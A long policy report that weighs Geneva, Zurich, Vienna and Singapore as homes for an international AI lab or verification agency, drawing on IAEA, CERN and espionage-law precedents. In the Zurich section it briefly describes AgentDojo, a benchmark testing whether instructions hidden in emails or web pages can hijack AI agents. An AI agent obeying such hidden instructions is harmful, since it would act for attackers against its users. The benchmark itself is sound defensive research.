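The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and expected to lose some 2,400 of its 9,400 posts by the middle of 2026. The UN's regular budget for 2026 was about $3.45 billion, with roughly 2,900 fewer posts than the year before. These figures are worldwide, and Geneva's losses are smaller, but UN managers have also looked for jobs they could move from Geneva and New York to cheaper cities. A photograph published with Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) shows UN staff in Geneva demonstrating against the cuts in May 2025.

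The Swiss government responded in June 2025 with a plan to spend 269 million francs supporting Geneva as a home for international organizations, which is good evidence that it wants to keep them and would probably be generous to a new one. An AI secretariat could also hire experienced people who have just lost their jobs, and it would have many offices to choose from. However, Swiss money cannot replace US contributions. Under the current scale, the United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget and China owes 20%.

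The greater danger for Geneva is that China gains influence there as the United States withdraws. In May 2025, while the United States was leaving the WHO, China promised the organization another $500 million over five years. Chinese officials also hope to tie the city's AI work to their own. China's foreign ministry has said it looks forward to "mutual reinforcement" between WAICO and the UN Dialogue. Nextgov reports that the White House already fears that adversaries such as China could shape global AI standards. American absence makes that more likely, and each further withdrawal makes it harder for Washington to see the UN in Geneva as neutral ground.

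An AI body in Geneva would therefore do better outside the existing UN agencies, with its own treaty, members and dues, as CERN has. This independence would keep a dispute over the WHO or the UN budget from closing an office that both powers still wanted open, though it would not protect the body from its own members.

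## Zurich: AI laboratories without a diplomatic quarter

An AI body with its own treaty would not need to be in Geneva, and if its main work were research, Zurich would be the more natural Swiss choice. Zurich has ETH Zurich, a federal technical university, and offices of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Very little diplomacy takes place there, since foreign embassies are in Bern and most international organizations are in Geneva.

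### The neutral hub of 2019

In March 2019 Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger of ETH's Center for Security Studies proposed a "politically neutral, international, and interdisciplinary hub for basic AI research". Fischer and Wenger (2019) worried that a few large companies, mainly American and Chinese, were drawing the best researchers away from public institutions. They also feared that companies and governments racing to be first would deploy immature systems and cause accidents.

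The hub would do basic research, including on alternatives to deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. It would also study technical and social risks, advise on norms, and train master's and doctoral students. Members would share the results and a computing infrastructure that none could afford alone. They would contribute according to their means, partly in kind if they preferred. Like the IAEA, the hub would be autonomous but report to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

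Fischer and Wenger thought Switzerland would be a credible host because it was neutral, stable and outside the EU, already hosted UN offices, and had worked to keep CERN's research civilian. It also had two strong technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, and a standard of living that might tempt researchers away from Silicon Valley. They also counted the big technology companies in Switzerland as an advantage, although those companies were hiring the researchers the hub would need.

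The proposal would open membership to every state, but it envisages a "coalition of the willing" from several regions starting the hub. No single state could then block the hub by refusing to join, but it could also open without the United States or China, and a government that stayed out would have less reason to trust its findings. The proposal does not discuss voting rules, which mattered a great deal at CERN and Laxenburg.

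No government has founded the hub. Diplomatic Courier's *A Politically Neutral Hub for AI Research*, a shorter article by the same authors, made the case again that June. Another paper from the period, quoted by the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, recommended building up Geneva as a center for digital governance instead. It suggested offering the city as a host for the Global Partnership on AI, a Franco-Canadian initiative whose secretariat went to Paris. In early 2023 Fischer still thought Switzerland a credible host, but she said cooperation on AI had become increasingly difficult and cited the new American controls on chip exports to China, according to Swissinfo's *A ‘neutral’ hub for artificial intelligence in the Swiss Alps*.

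### The computing network and the Davos lab

The closest Switzerland has come to building the hub is the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which it launched in Davos in January 2024. Its founders, none of them American or Chinese, were the Swiss foreign ministry, ETH, EPFL, the Swiss national computing center, a European network of AI researchers, the pan-African group Data Science Africa, and Finland's state computing center.

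ICAIN lends researchers computing power they could not otherwise get, mainly on the Swiss supercomputer Alps and on LUMI in Finland. Applicants must propose a project and publish the results, including details of the models and training data. The launch announcement from ETH Zurich (2024) gives no budget, and the founders still had to secure financing that year.

ICAIN's first joint project with Data Science Africa aimed to make farming more resilient to climate change. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* lists later work on plant diseases, a medical language model, and a tool for international humanitarian law. It also mentions the Red Cross as a partner and records a call for continued funding. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) adds a partnership with AI Singapore, a national research program, to adapt a Swiss language model for Southeast Asia. These useful projects are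 development aid in the form of computing time. ICAIN has not tested whether Washington and Beijing would both send scientists to Switzerland to work on dangerous capabilities.

Lab42, a private attempt at a neutral AI lab, opened in a villa in Davos in July 2022 with about a dozen researchers. It had backing from the town's mayor, who wanted AI research that was neither corporate nor state-run. Its founder, the neuroscientist Pascal Kaufmann, believed that progress depended on understanding the brain. The lab recruited people through online contests, including one based on a set of visual puzzles called ARC. The best AI systems could then solve about 20% of the puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on a version of the test, using far more computing power than a small donor-funded lab could buy.

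Lab42 was neutral in that no government or technology company owned it. But no government had joined it, and Kaufmann would not name some of its private donors. That secrecy would be unacceptable at a lab that wanted the trust of two rival powers. Davos also has only 11,000 inhabitants and too little housing. Zurich has housing problems too, but researchers there can change employers without moving to another town.

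### ETH and the company offices

Several ETH groups already work on problems that an AI safety lab would study. Florian Tramèr's group looks for ways to attack AI models. It helped create AgentDojo, a test of whether instructions hidden in an email or web page can hijack an AI agent. The American safety institute later used AgentDojo to test an Anthropic model. Martin Vechev's group helped turn the EU's AI law into technical tests for language models. Andreas Krause, who heads the ETH AI Center, works on systems that learn without taking dangerous actions. He also served with American and Chinese experts on a UN advisory body on AI.

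Google is the largest American technology employer in Zurich, with about 5,000 staff at last count. Many of them work on products such as Search and YouTube, so far fewer are AI researchers. OpenAI set up its office in late 2024 with three computer-vision researchers from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. All three left for Meta within about seven months, which suggests that a few departures could empty a new office. Anthropic opened a research office around the same time and also hired from DeepMind. Microsoft has a computer-vision lab in the city, Meta works on virtual and augmented reality there, and Apple has a machine-learning team. IBM's research lab, in the suburb of Rüschlikon, is the oldest and works on computing hardware as well as AI. These companies seldom publish headcounts for a single city.

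The companies are closely tied to the university. Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026) reports that they pay for ETH research and offer internships and mentors. Google gave the ETH AI Center 500,000 francs in 2026 and supported three doctoral researchers. Nobody has exact figures on where graduates go, but Krause said a large share of those from his center join big technology companies. The Swiss Science Council's *Synergise. Strategise. Realise* (2026) also describes a brain drain of senior AI researchers from universities to industry.

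A neutral lab would face the same competition and would probably be outbid on pay most of the time. Its best chance would be to recruit people who wanted to do public research for a year or two and could then return to their old jobs across town. The institute at Laxenburg relied on similar short appointments, but its recruits usually had to move to another country.

### Alps and who may use it

Switzerland's main public supercomputer for AI research, Alps, is in Lugano, about two hours from Zurich by train. ETH's national computing center runs it, and researchers use it remotely. It has more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. In early 2025 it was the seventh most powerful in the world, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*.

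Most AI projects get onto Alps through the Swiss AI Initiative, which ETH and EPFL launched in 2023. Small grants last six months and larger ones last a year. For the larger grants, outside reviewers judge the science, the team, the likely impact and the feasibility. Two reviewers from the computing center then check that the software is ready and uses the machine efficiently, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Nationality is not among these criteria. Some researchers abroad can get access through ICAIN.

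The initiative started with more than 10 million hours of chip time, roughly six weeks' use of the whole machine. Its best-known product is Apertus, a language model that ETH, EPFL and the computing center released in September 2025 along with its training data and methods. People had downloaded it more than six million times within a year, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*. American and Chinese researchers could study it together without asking a company's permission. Apertus would suit a lab restricted to public models, but researchers would learn little from it about the newest dangerous capabilities because it is well behind the frontier.

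A lab that wanted to keep up would need far more compute. *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Switzerland has invested millions to depend less on American technology companies, but that many people consider true AI sovereignty out of reach. The Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations proposes that a European "CERN for AI" spend €35 billion on computing over three years. The universities' AI institute has 20 million francs from the ETH Board for the four years to 2028, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair because that sum leaves out the cost of Alps, but Switzerland could not pay for a frontier lab by itself.

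The chips are also subject to American law. When Washington briefly planned to limit Swiss purchases in January 2025, Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI center, told Swissinfo that the country could not risk running short of compute. Under the American chip rules of November 2026, before hiring any Chinese staff, a joint lab would need a written answer from Washington on whether they could log in to Alps.

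### How American is Zurich?

Company offices make it easier to recruit in Zurich but may also make the city look less neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to serve customers in China. *Google's business dealings with Israel* (Gajardo and Fichter, 2026) reports that Google sells Israel cloud services that its staff partly developed in Switzerland and that may have military uses. A Chinese official could reasonably worry that a lab's staff would have friends and former colleagues at companies that work closely with the US government, and might later work for those companies themselves.

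This worry has not kept Chinese officials out of the city. Yang Jiechi met American officials in Zurich in 2021 and Liu He did so in 2023, when Google had been there for well over a decade. But OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet arrived, and one-day meetings are weak evidence of how China views a permanent lab. Better evidence comes from Beijing, where Microsoft has run a large research lab since 1998 and many leading Chinese AI researchers began their careers. China does not seem to regard a city as compromised because it hosts an American corporate lab, and no Chinese official is known to have objected to Zurich on these grounds.

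Chinese researchers also work in Zurich. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, has a research center there for computing systems. ETH manages a Swiss government program for scientific cooperation with Asia, including China. These ties make the city less one-sided than its AI companies alone would make it, though they could worry Washington. American companies would not want a joint lab to give Huawei easy access to people who know about their unreleased models.

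Swiss institutions have started to set limits. In late 2024 ETH announced stricter security checks on applicants from countries it considers high-risk, including China. The checks cover nationality, previous universities, funding and proposed field, and ETH says export controls and sanctions require them. Chinese students complained of discrimination. ETH denied having a blanket ban, but applicants from Chinese universities with military links have a poor chance of being admitted to study advanced computing.

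Washington has also put pressure on businesses in the city. In 2024, a US congressional committee questioned the Zurich-based industrial group ABB about its equipment on Chinese-built cranes in American ports, according to the Taipei Times (2024). A Zurich lab with a Chinese partner should expect similar questions.

A lab could avoid some of these limits through its legal form. Switzerland issues only 8,500 work permits a year for people from outside Europe, including American and Chinese engineers. Staff of an intergovernmental organization with a headquarters agreement receive special cards from the foreign ministry and do not count toward this quota. A nongovernmental lab modeled on Laxenburg might not get the same treatment. Joint posts with ETH would appeal to researchers but would also subject them to the university's security checks. The lab would therefore do better to sign its own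 agreement with the Swiss government and keep its appointments separate from ETH's.

Swiss dependence on foreign technology is harder to fix. In the weeks before the September 2026 vote on neutrality, Ibrahim (2026) asked in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral* whether a country that relies on both powers for AI and cloud computing could still be neutral. In a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS, republished by Swissinfo, Apertus co-founder Antoine Bosselut warns that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut off Swiss users overnight. The report adds that the same is true of Chinese models. A lab could reduce this risk by using open models, but it would still need American chips.

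### Europe and the population cap

Political disputes unrelated to science have repeatedly interrupted Swiss access to European research. In 2014 Swiss voters narrowly approved limits on immigration, and the EU responded by restricting Swiss participation in its main research program. After talks on a wider agreement with the EU collapsed in 2021, Switzerland lost full access to the next program, Horizon Europe. Swiss universities returned in January 2025, but their long-term access depends on a new package of agreements with the EU.

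In June 2026 voters rejected a proposal that could have started the cycle again. The Swiss People's Party proposal would have required the permanent population, then a little over 9 million, to stay below 10 million until 2050. At 9.5 million the government would have had to act, for instance by restricting asylum and family reunification. If the population stayed above 10 million, Switzerland would eventually have had to end its agreement with the EU on the free movement of people. Several other agreements lapse automatically if that one ends, and the EU would probably have cut research ties too, as it did after 2014.

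The rejection was good news for any lab in Zurich, since researchers would be reluctant to come if their families might not be able to join them. But 100,000 signatures are enough to force another vote. A host agreement should therefore guarantee entry for staff and their families, even if immigration law changes.

The EU may also build its own "CERN for AI" without Switzerland. A European Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo in 2025 that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, feared that Brussels might keep non-members out of strategic AI projects, as it does in cybersecurity.

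Exclusion would deprive Swiss researchers of money, partners and access to European data centers. It would do less harm to a lab that needed both American and Chinese members. The Centre for Future Generations wants the European project open to "like-minded" countries outside the EU, a group that could well include Switzerland but would be unlikely to include China. A Zurich lab inside that project might have to choose between European money and Chinese members. Fischer and Wenger saw Switzerland's position outside the EU as an advantage for much the same reason.

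### A lab in Zurich, a secretariat in Geneva

A Zurich lab would not need many diplomats nearby. Its governing council might meet two or three times a year, and member states could send people from their embassies in Bern or their missions in Geneva. A secretariat for AI talks would need those missions every week and would have little use for ETH or the Alps supercomputer. Digital Watch's *Switzerland's unique AI path* describes a similar division proposed by Jovan Kurbalija, who runs a Geneva-based foundation, in which Zurich provides innovation and Geneva provides governance.

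Swiss law can give organizations outside Geneva the same kind of legal protection as those in Geneva. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has been in Basel since 1930, and both the American and Chinese central banks are members. Its experience also shows that shared technology can draw political criticism. In October 2024 the bank left mBridge, a payments project it had developed with China's central bank and others, after critics said the system could help countries evade American sanctions. The bank's head denied that it left for political reasons.

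Separate sites would let each body hold only the information it needed. A secretariat in Geneva could keep confidential records of chips and inspections, a train ride away from the company offices, while a lab in Zurich worked on public models and published its results. If Washington or Beijing withdrew its scientists from the lab, the secretariat could carry on. But both bodies would still be in Switzerland, so an American tariff threat or a Swiss decision to sanction China would affect both at once.

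## Vienna: nuclear verification and a neutral member of the EU

Putting an AI secretariat and an AI lab in different countries would spread the risk, and Vienna is an obvious second location. It would especially suit a verification body, because the IAEA and the nuclear test-ban organization are both headquartered there. But Austria's EU membership makes it less free than Switzerland to stay out of disputes with China, and Vienna has a long-standing reputation for spying.

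### Neutrality inside the EU

Austria accepted neutrality to get its independence back. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had occupied the country since 1945. In April 1955 an Austrian delegation agreed in Moscow that Austria would practice neutrality as Switzerland did, according to Austria-Forum's *Neutralität*. The United States was not especially happy about Austrian neutrality but accepted it to end the occupation, according to Austria in USA's *Austrians as Cold War Mediators*.

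Parliament passed the neutrality law that October. In ICL's English text of the *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), Austria declares its permanent neutrality "of her own free will" and promises never to join a military alliance or allow foreign military bases on its territory. The law has constitutional rank, so repealing it would take a two-thirds majority in parliament. It does not mention trade, sanctions or technology.

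Austria joined the EU on January 1, 1995, to tie itself more closely to Western Europe politically and economically, according to the Austrian Parliament's *EU Dossier EU Beitritt* (2025). *Österreichs bröckelnde Neutralität* (2026), a study by the German anti-militarist group IMI, notes that Austria joined without a reservation for neutrality. Under Article 23j of its constitution (Jusline, *Art. 23j B-VG*), Austria takes part in the EU's common foreign policy, including measures that restrict economic relations with other countries.

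Jašić finds in *Austrian Permanent Neutrality in the Legal Framework of the EU* that Austria still may not join alliances, host foreign troops or take part in combat. The EU treaty has a mutual defense clause, with an exception for neutral members. Defense News' *Sweden and Finland have dropped neutrality. Austria still fetes it* (2024) reports that legal experts nevertheless expect a real attack on the EU to force Austria to give up some of its neutrality. Christoph Schwarz, a researcher in Vienna, told the publication that the public probably doesn't realize how far the law "has been hollowed out".

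Economic policy matters more for an AI body. EU sanctions need every member's agreement, so Austria could block them, but it agreed to the 2021 Xinjiang sanctions, which Switzerland did not adopt. Austria has no veto over tariffs. It abstained in the October 2024 vote on extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars but still had to apply them. It also applies the EU's common list of export controls on goods with military uses, although Austrian officials issue the licenses.

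The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies in Austria. It exempts models built solely for scientific research, so a lab would probably have little trouble with it, and a headquarters agreement could settle any remaining doubts. American companies might need more reassurance, because the act lets the European Commission demand information about the general-purpose models they sell in Europe. They would want a guarantee that the Commission could not gain access to anything they lent to a lab in Vienna.

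### How Beijing and Washington treat Vienna

Chinese officials have recently courted Austria as a friendly member of the EU. In June 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked his Austrian counterpart, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, to help improve relations between China and the EU, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks Austria's help in easing China-EU tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese FM meets Austrian counterpart* (2026) reports that he praised Austria's "rational and pragmatic China policy". In Beijing on November 6, Xi Jinping offered Chancellor Christian Stocker cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with Austrian Chancellor Christian Stocker* (2026). Neither Chinese account mentions neutrality.

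The United States keeps separate missions in Vienna to Austria, to the UN offices and to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), as *Continuity and Cooperation* notes. American and Chinese diplomats took part in the Vienna negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA then verified. In June 2020 American officials invited China to join arms-control talks with Russia in Vienna. China refused because its nuclear arsenal was much smaller, not because of the location, and the Americans published a photograph of Chinese flags in front of empty seats.

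Austria has also admitted people its EU partners wanted to exclude. In February 2023 it gave visas to Russian lawmakers under EU sanctions to attend an OSCE assembly in Vienna. Politicians from about 20 countries protested, and the government replied that it had duties as a host. Two months earlier, Poland had kept Russia's foreign minister out of an OSCE meeting in Łódź. For a Chinese official worried about EU sanctions, Austria's decision is better evidence of access than its neutrality law, because it shows what the country did under pressure.

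Austria takes sides on some questions about AI. It campaigns for a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, which the United States has resisted, and it hosted an international conference on these weapons in Vienna in April 2024. But Austria also campaigned for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the United States and China both rejected, and neither country left the Vienna-based IAEA because of it.

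### How Vienna got the atomic agency

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear program, did not want the agency in Vienna. In March 1956 one commissioner, Willard Libby, argued for New York City, according to the commission's notes in ICAAD's *Agenda Planning Session* (1956). Other minutes published by ICAAD, an advocacy group, show that the commissioners wanted a site in the United States, with Geneva as their second choice.

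Austria had started lobbying UN members the same month. Elbrick's *Austrian Interest in Selection of Vienna as Permanent Site for IAEA* (1956), an internal State Department report, described Vienna as well ahead by May 24. The Soviet bloc, India and many West European governments supported it. Geneva had technical advantages and seemed acceptable to Moscow too, but the politics favored Vienna.

Elbrick expected Austria's ambassador to argue that Austria was militarily neutral but leaned toward the West, and that unlike Switzerland it belonged to the UN. He also expected the ambassador to say that an international agency might help preserve Austria's independence, that the Soviets could claim the West had abandoned Austria if Washington opposed Vienna, and that Washington should save its disagreements with Moscow for harder questions. Elbrick thought that opposing Vienna would do considerable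 political damage and probably fail, and he recommended telling the ambassador that many of his points were valid.

Copenhagen and Rio de Janeiro were also candidates when governments met that autumn to finish the agency's statute. David Fischer, a former IAEA official who wrote its commissioned history, says Vienna was acceptable to both superpowers because it lay on the frontier between their spheres of influence. Governments expected the agency to store large amounts of nuclear material, which was another reason to choose neutral ground. The conference backed Vienna in October 1956, and the agency's first General Conference confirmed the choice a year later, according to the IAEA.

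Austria wanted the agency partly for its own protection. Germany had annexed the country in 1938. David Fischer reports that an Austrian diplomat later told lunch guests that only Mexico had noticed, but that the world would notice if it happened again with an international organization in Vienna. The House of Austrian History (hdgö) similarly describes hosting as an insurance policy for a small country between nuclear powers.

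The Soviet reasons are harder to establish, because the American memo records Moscow's support without explaining it. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* describes the choice of city as little studied. Most likely, both superpowers found an independent Austria useful as a buffer, and placing the agency in Vienna was an easy way to support the country. Washington and Beijing have no comparable interest in Austria today. China joined the IAEA only in 1984, so it had no part in the decision, but it has now worked with the agency in Vienna for more than four decades.

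### Inspectors, laboratories and sensors

The IAEA has the most useful experience for an AI verification body. Its inspectors count nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and collect dust from surfaces inside nuclear plants. Its laboratories at Seibersdorf, about 35 kilometers from Vienna, analyze the dust for traces of undeclared work. They also send coded samples to laboratories in other countries, which test them without knowing their origin. An AI agency could similarly have outside experts check test results without telling them which company's model was involved.

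Some IAEA inspectors work from regional offices in Toronto and Tokyo rather than from Vienna. An AI agency could put small offices near the main American and Chinese data centers. It could also borrow from the IAEA's agreement with its host. The Centre for International Law's *1957 Agreement Between the IAEA and the Republic of Austria* (2019) includes articles on transit, residence and member states' missions.

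In July 1959, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union asked Austria to host a second verification body in Vienna, to police a ban on nuclear tests. Austria agreed within days, as the N.Z. Press Association's *A-Test Ban Body* reported. The test-ban talks failed to create that body, and Vienna got one only after governments completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The organization's network, planned to have more than 300 stations and laboratories, detects vibrations, underwater sound and radioactive particles, and sends the data to a center in Vienna.

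The treaty is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it. The organization therefore cannot carry out the on-site inspections the treaty provides for, but its sensors detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. An AI agency might likewise start by monitoring data centers remotely before governments agreed to inspections. But it could not share its data as freely, because records of chip use reveal far more secrets than seismic readings do.

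The OSCE is less relevant because its 57 member states include the United States and Russia but not China. Its members notify each other of military activities through a round-the-clock communications network, which would be a useful model for the planned US-China channel for AI incidents. But the OSCE decides by consensus, and Russia has repeatedly blocked its budget.

Vienna also hosts the secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate export controls on weapons and technology with military uses. China is not a member and probably would not consider the arrangement neutral.

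### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the following month. The best-known versions of this proposal do not appear to name Vienna as the headquarters. The argument for Vienna is that it already has experienced staff and institutions.

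Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would spread AI's benefits as well as police it, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Countries that complied could import advanced chips. He thinks AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear exporters' list of dual-use goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

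His argument depends on frontier models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. If developers found a way to train them with far fewer chips, or across many small data centers, an inspector would learn much less from counting chips.

Some nuclear verification skills would carry over to AI. Experienced IAEA staff know how to plan an inspection, compare an inventory with what a state has declared, seal equipment against tampering and protect confidential reports. Analysts who look for hidden nuclear plants in satellite images could learn to look for undeclared data centers. Lawyers who have negotiated access to military sites would also be valuable.

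Nuclear physics would be of little use to an AI agency. Enriching uranium leaves particles that an inspector can find weeks later, but a chip may keep no trace of what it computed last month. The agency would need chip designers, cryptographers and people who can test frontier models, and most of them work in the United States or China.

The IAEA also has little experience of inspecting the two countries that would matter most. Most of its inspections take place in states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China chose which of their civilian nuclear facilities to offer for inspection. Neither has had to accept inspections of its most sensitive work, which an AI agreement might require.

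Even so, the IAEA's founders gave the agency a power that became much more important than they expected. In 1956 Thailand proposed that any state could ask the agency to inspect the state's own nuclear activities. According to David Fischer, the more cynical delegations thought this naive, because no sensible government would inflict inspections on itself. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agency could start with a similar clause, even if no government intended to use it at first.

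### Who could supply the AI skills

The Institute of Science and Technology Austria, in Klosterneuburg outside Vienna, has the area's strongest group of AI researchers. Dan Alistarh's team develops ways to compress large models to run on fewer chips, work that would help an inspector judge what a given number of chips can do. Thomas Henzinger works on mathematical proofs that software behaves as intended, and Christoph Lampert works on making machine learning reliable.

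TU Wien, the city's technical university, has a center for AI and machine learning and is strong in logic and formal verification. The University of Vienna has groups in data mining and language processing, and the Austrian Research Institute for AI has worked in the city since the 1980s. Several of these institutions belong to Bilateral AI, a national research program led from Linz by Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented an influential type of neural network in the 1990s. Vienna has no company research labs on the scale of Zurich's.

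The main public supercomputer is MUSICA, which is split between Vienna, Linz and Innsbruck. It has roughly a thousand advanced Nvidia chips, about a tenth as many as Switzerland's Alps supercomputer. In 2025 the EU chose Austria for one of its "AI factories", which will include a new machine in Vienna and give companies and researchers computing time and technical help. These computers would be enough to develop inspection methods and study small open models, but not to train models near the frontier.

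### Why spies came to Vienna

Four armies occupied Vienna for a decade after the Second World War, and it then became a neutral capital close to the Iron Curtain. ADST's *United States Mission*, a collection of interviews with American diplomats, describes how intelligence work there expanded after East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. One interviewer joked that 5% of Austria's national income came from both sides paying for the same false information. American officials questioned the many Eastern Europeans who lived in or passed through the city about conditions at home.

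Vienna has remained a center of espionage since the Cold War ended. Vindobona's *Vienna, a Hub for Espionage since the Cold War* (2025) reports that spying has intensified in recent years, often under the cover of official institutions. Because Vienna hosts international organizations, governments can post intelligence officers there with diplomatic immunity. The Russians whom Austria has expelled worked at Russia's embassy and at its missions to the UN and the OSCE, according to The Straits Times' *Austria toughening espionage law to address Vienna’s ‘den of spies’ image* (2026). Vienna's large diplomatic community would help an AI agency, but it would also make the agency easier to spy on.

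A verification body has to expect its own members to spy on it, and moving the IAEA to another city would not end this, because members can do some of it remotely. In 2004 the Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted phone calls of Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, and was looking for material to use against his reappointment. In 2019 hackers broke into dozens of UN servers in Vienna and Geneva.

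### What Austrian law punishes

Austria's criminal code sets a maximum of five years in prison for running or supporting a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria". Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?* concludes that people could spy on the UN or the OSCE from Vienna without punishment. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Austria is preparing a major reform of its anti-espionage legislation* says the same about the IAEA, though Ukraine has an interest in stopping Russian spies.

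This slightly overstates the gap. The code also bans running or supporting a military intelligence service for a foreign power, as ABC News' *Austria tightens laws against spying to protect the international organizations it hosts* (2026) explains. Russia's military intelligence agency therefore already faced some legal risk in Vienna, though a civilian agency that stole an international body's files without harming Austria faced much less.

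Even a strong law has little effect on diplomats. In April 2026 Austria asked Russia to lift the immunity of embassy staff suspected of spying, and Russia refused. Austria could only expel them, as Vindobona's *A Blow to "Antennenwald"* reports. (The German word, "forest of antennas", refers to the equipment on Russian buildings in Vienna.) It expelled four more Russian diplomats in October, bringing the total since 2020 to 18. Prosecutors have also pursued people without immunity. One indictment combines charges of bribery and abuse of office with an allegation of spying for Russia.

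The government presented a tougher espionage bill on November 11, 2026. The maximum sentence for spying against Austria would rise to ten years, and spying on the EU or an international organization would carry up to five. Recruiting an agent or agreeing to be one would become a crime. Penalties would also rise for cybercrime connected to foreign intelligence services, according to News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026). The bill still faced several weeks of review before going to parliament. The previous government had announced a similar plan in 2024 but failed to agree on a law before that year's election.

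The bill, as News.at describes it, protects international organizations that have their seat in Austria. A testing center in Vienna with its legal headquarters in Geneva might not qualify, and a nongovernmental lab modeled on the institute at Laxenburg might not either. Austria already punishes the theft of business secrets for use abroad, which would give companies some protection, but a new AI body should ask for explicit coverage in its headquarters agreement.

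Austria has also become stricter about whom it lets in. Meinl-Reisinger said the government had refused entry visas for diplomats in 63 cases since March 2025. Such refusals may well keep out spies, but an AI agency would need to know who decides whether to admit one of its own Chinese or American employees if that person is suspected of spying. If Austria could turn away staff on secret evidence, one of the agency's member states could try to influence Austria's decisions by giving it intelligence about a rival's engineers.

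A 2025 law also lets the Austrian authorities read encrypted messages on a suspect's phone in cases involving terrorism, threats to the constitution or espionage, as The International's *Austrian Parliament Approves Surveillance of Messenger Services* reports. A court must approve each case, but the authorities need not suspect that a crime has already taken place, according to Heise's *Austria*. The power could help catch someone spying on an AI agency. It could also expose the agency's messages, so the agency's headquarters agreement should state whether the police may use this power on its staff.

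### What to keep in Vienna

An AI agency could limit the damage from espionage by keeping model weights out of Vienna. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the company's permission, and nobody could take the copy back. In 2024 Belfield judged that even the leading companies could not reliably stop criminal groups or insiders from stealing weights, let alone a capable state. A new public agency in a city full of intelligence officers would probably do no better.

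The agency's staff could instead test models on computers controlled by the companies and bring back only the results. The IAEA is a partial precedent. Governments expected it to store nuclear material when they chose Vienna for its headquarters, but it did not open its own reserve of reactor fuel until 2019, and it put that reserve in Kazakhstan.

Test results would still need protection. A report that a model can help design a weapon, or that a certain prompt defeats its safeguards, would be useful to a foreign military or a criminal. The agency could keep the most dangerous details at the test site and send only a summary to Vienna. But if the United States and China each had to trust the other's summaries, they would lose much of the benefit of a common agency. Inspectors from both countries would need to see the full results at the site, and the agency would have to protect those inspectors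 from being recruited as spies as carefully as it protected its computers.

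## Singapore: trusted by both sides and pressed by both

Unlike Switzerland and Austria, Singapore has never promised by law to stay out of other countries' wars, and American warships use its naval base. Even so, American and Chinese researchers have met there twice to agree on a detailed agenda for AI safety research, and companies from both countries have opened AI offices there. In 2026 Washington and Beijing each showed that being based in Singapore does not put a company or its chips beyond their reach.

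### Non-alignment without a law

Singapore became independent in 1965 as a small city between much larger neighbors, and its leaders have practiced non-alignment since. No law requires this, but the same party has governed since 1959 and has changed the policy little.

Singapore's defense ties lean clearly toward the United States. A 1990 agreement, extended in 2019 for another 15 years, lets American forces use its air and naval bases. Singapore's pilots train in the United States, and its air force is buying American F-35 fighters. Neither country has promised to defend the other. Singapore also signed a defense agreement with China a month after the 2019 extension, and the two navies hold joint exercises, but China has no similar access to bases. Austria's neutrality law, by contrast, forbids foreign bases. If war broke out over Taiwan, American ships might be refueling a short drive from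 an AI agency's offices, and Chinese officials would surely consider that before agreeing to the site.

The economic ties are more balanced. China has been Singapore's largest trading partner in goods since 2013, while the United States is its largest foreign investor. Both have used their position to put pressure on Singapore. In November 2016, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armored vehicles returning from an exercise in Taiwan and held them for about two months. In April 2025, the United States put a 10% tariff on Singapore's goods, despite a free-trade agreement and an American trade surplus with Singapore.

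Singapore's policy of non-alignment allows it to take sides on a principle. In 2022 it imposed sanctions on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine, arguing that small states cannot accept the use of force to change borders. These were its first sanctions without UN backing in more than 40 years. Switzerland, which is neutral by law, also imposed sanctions, and Russia put both on its list of unfriendly countries.

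### A small diplomatic quarter

Singapore hosts several smaller international bodies to which both the United States and China belong, though no UN agency has its headquarters there and the city has fewer than half as many foreign missions as Geneva. APEC has had its secretariat in Singapore since 1993. It calls its members "economies" rather than states, which lets Taiwan take part alongside China. An AI body that wanted Taiwan's chip expertise could copy this wording.

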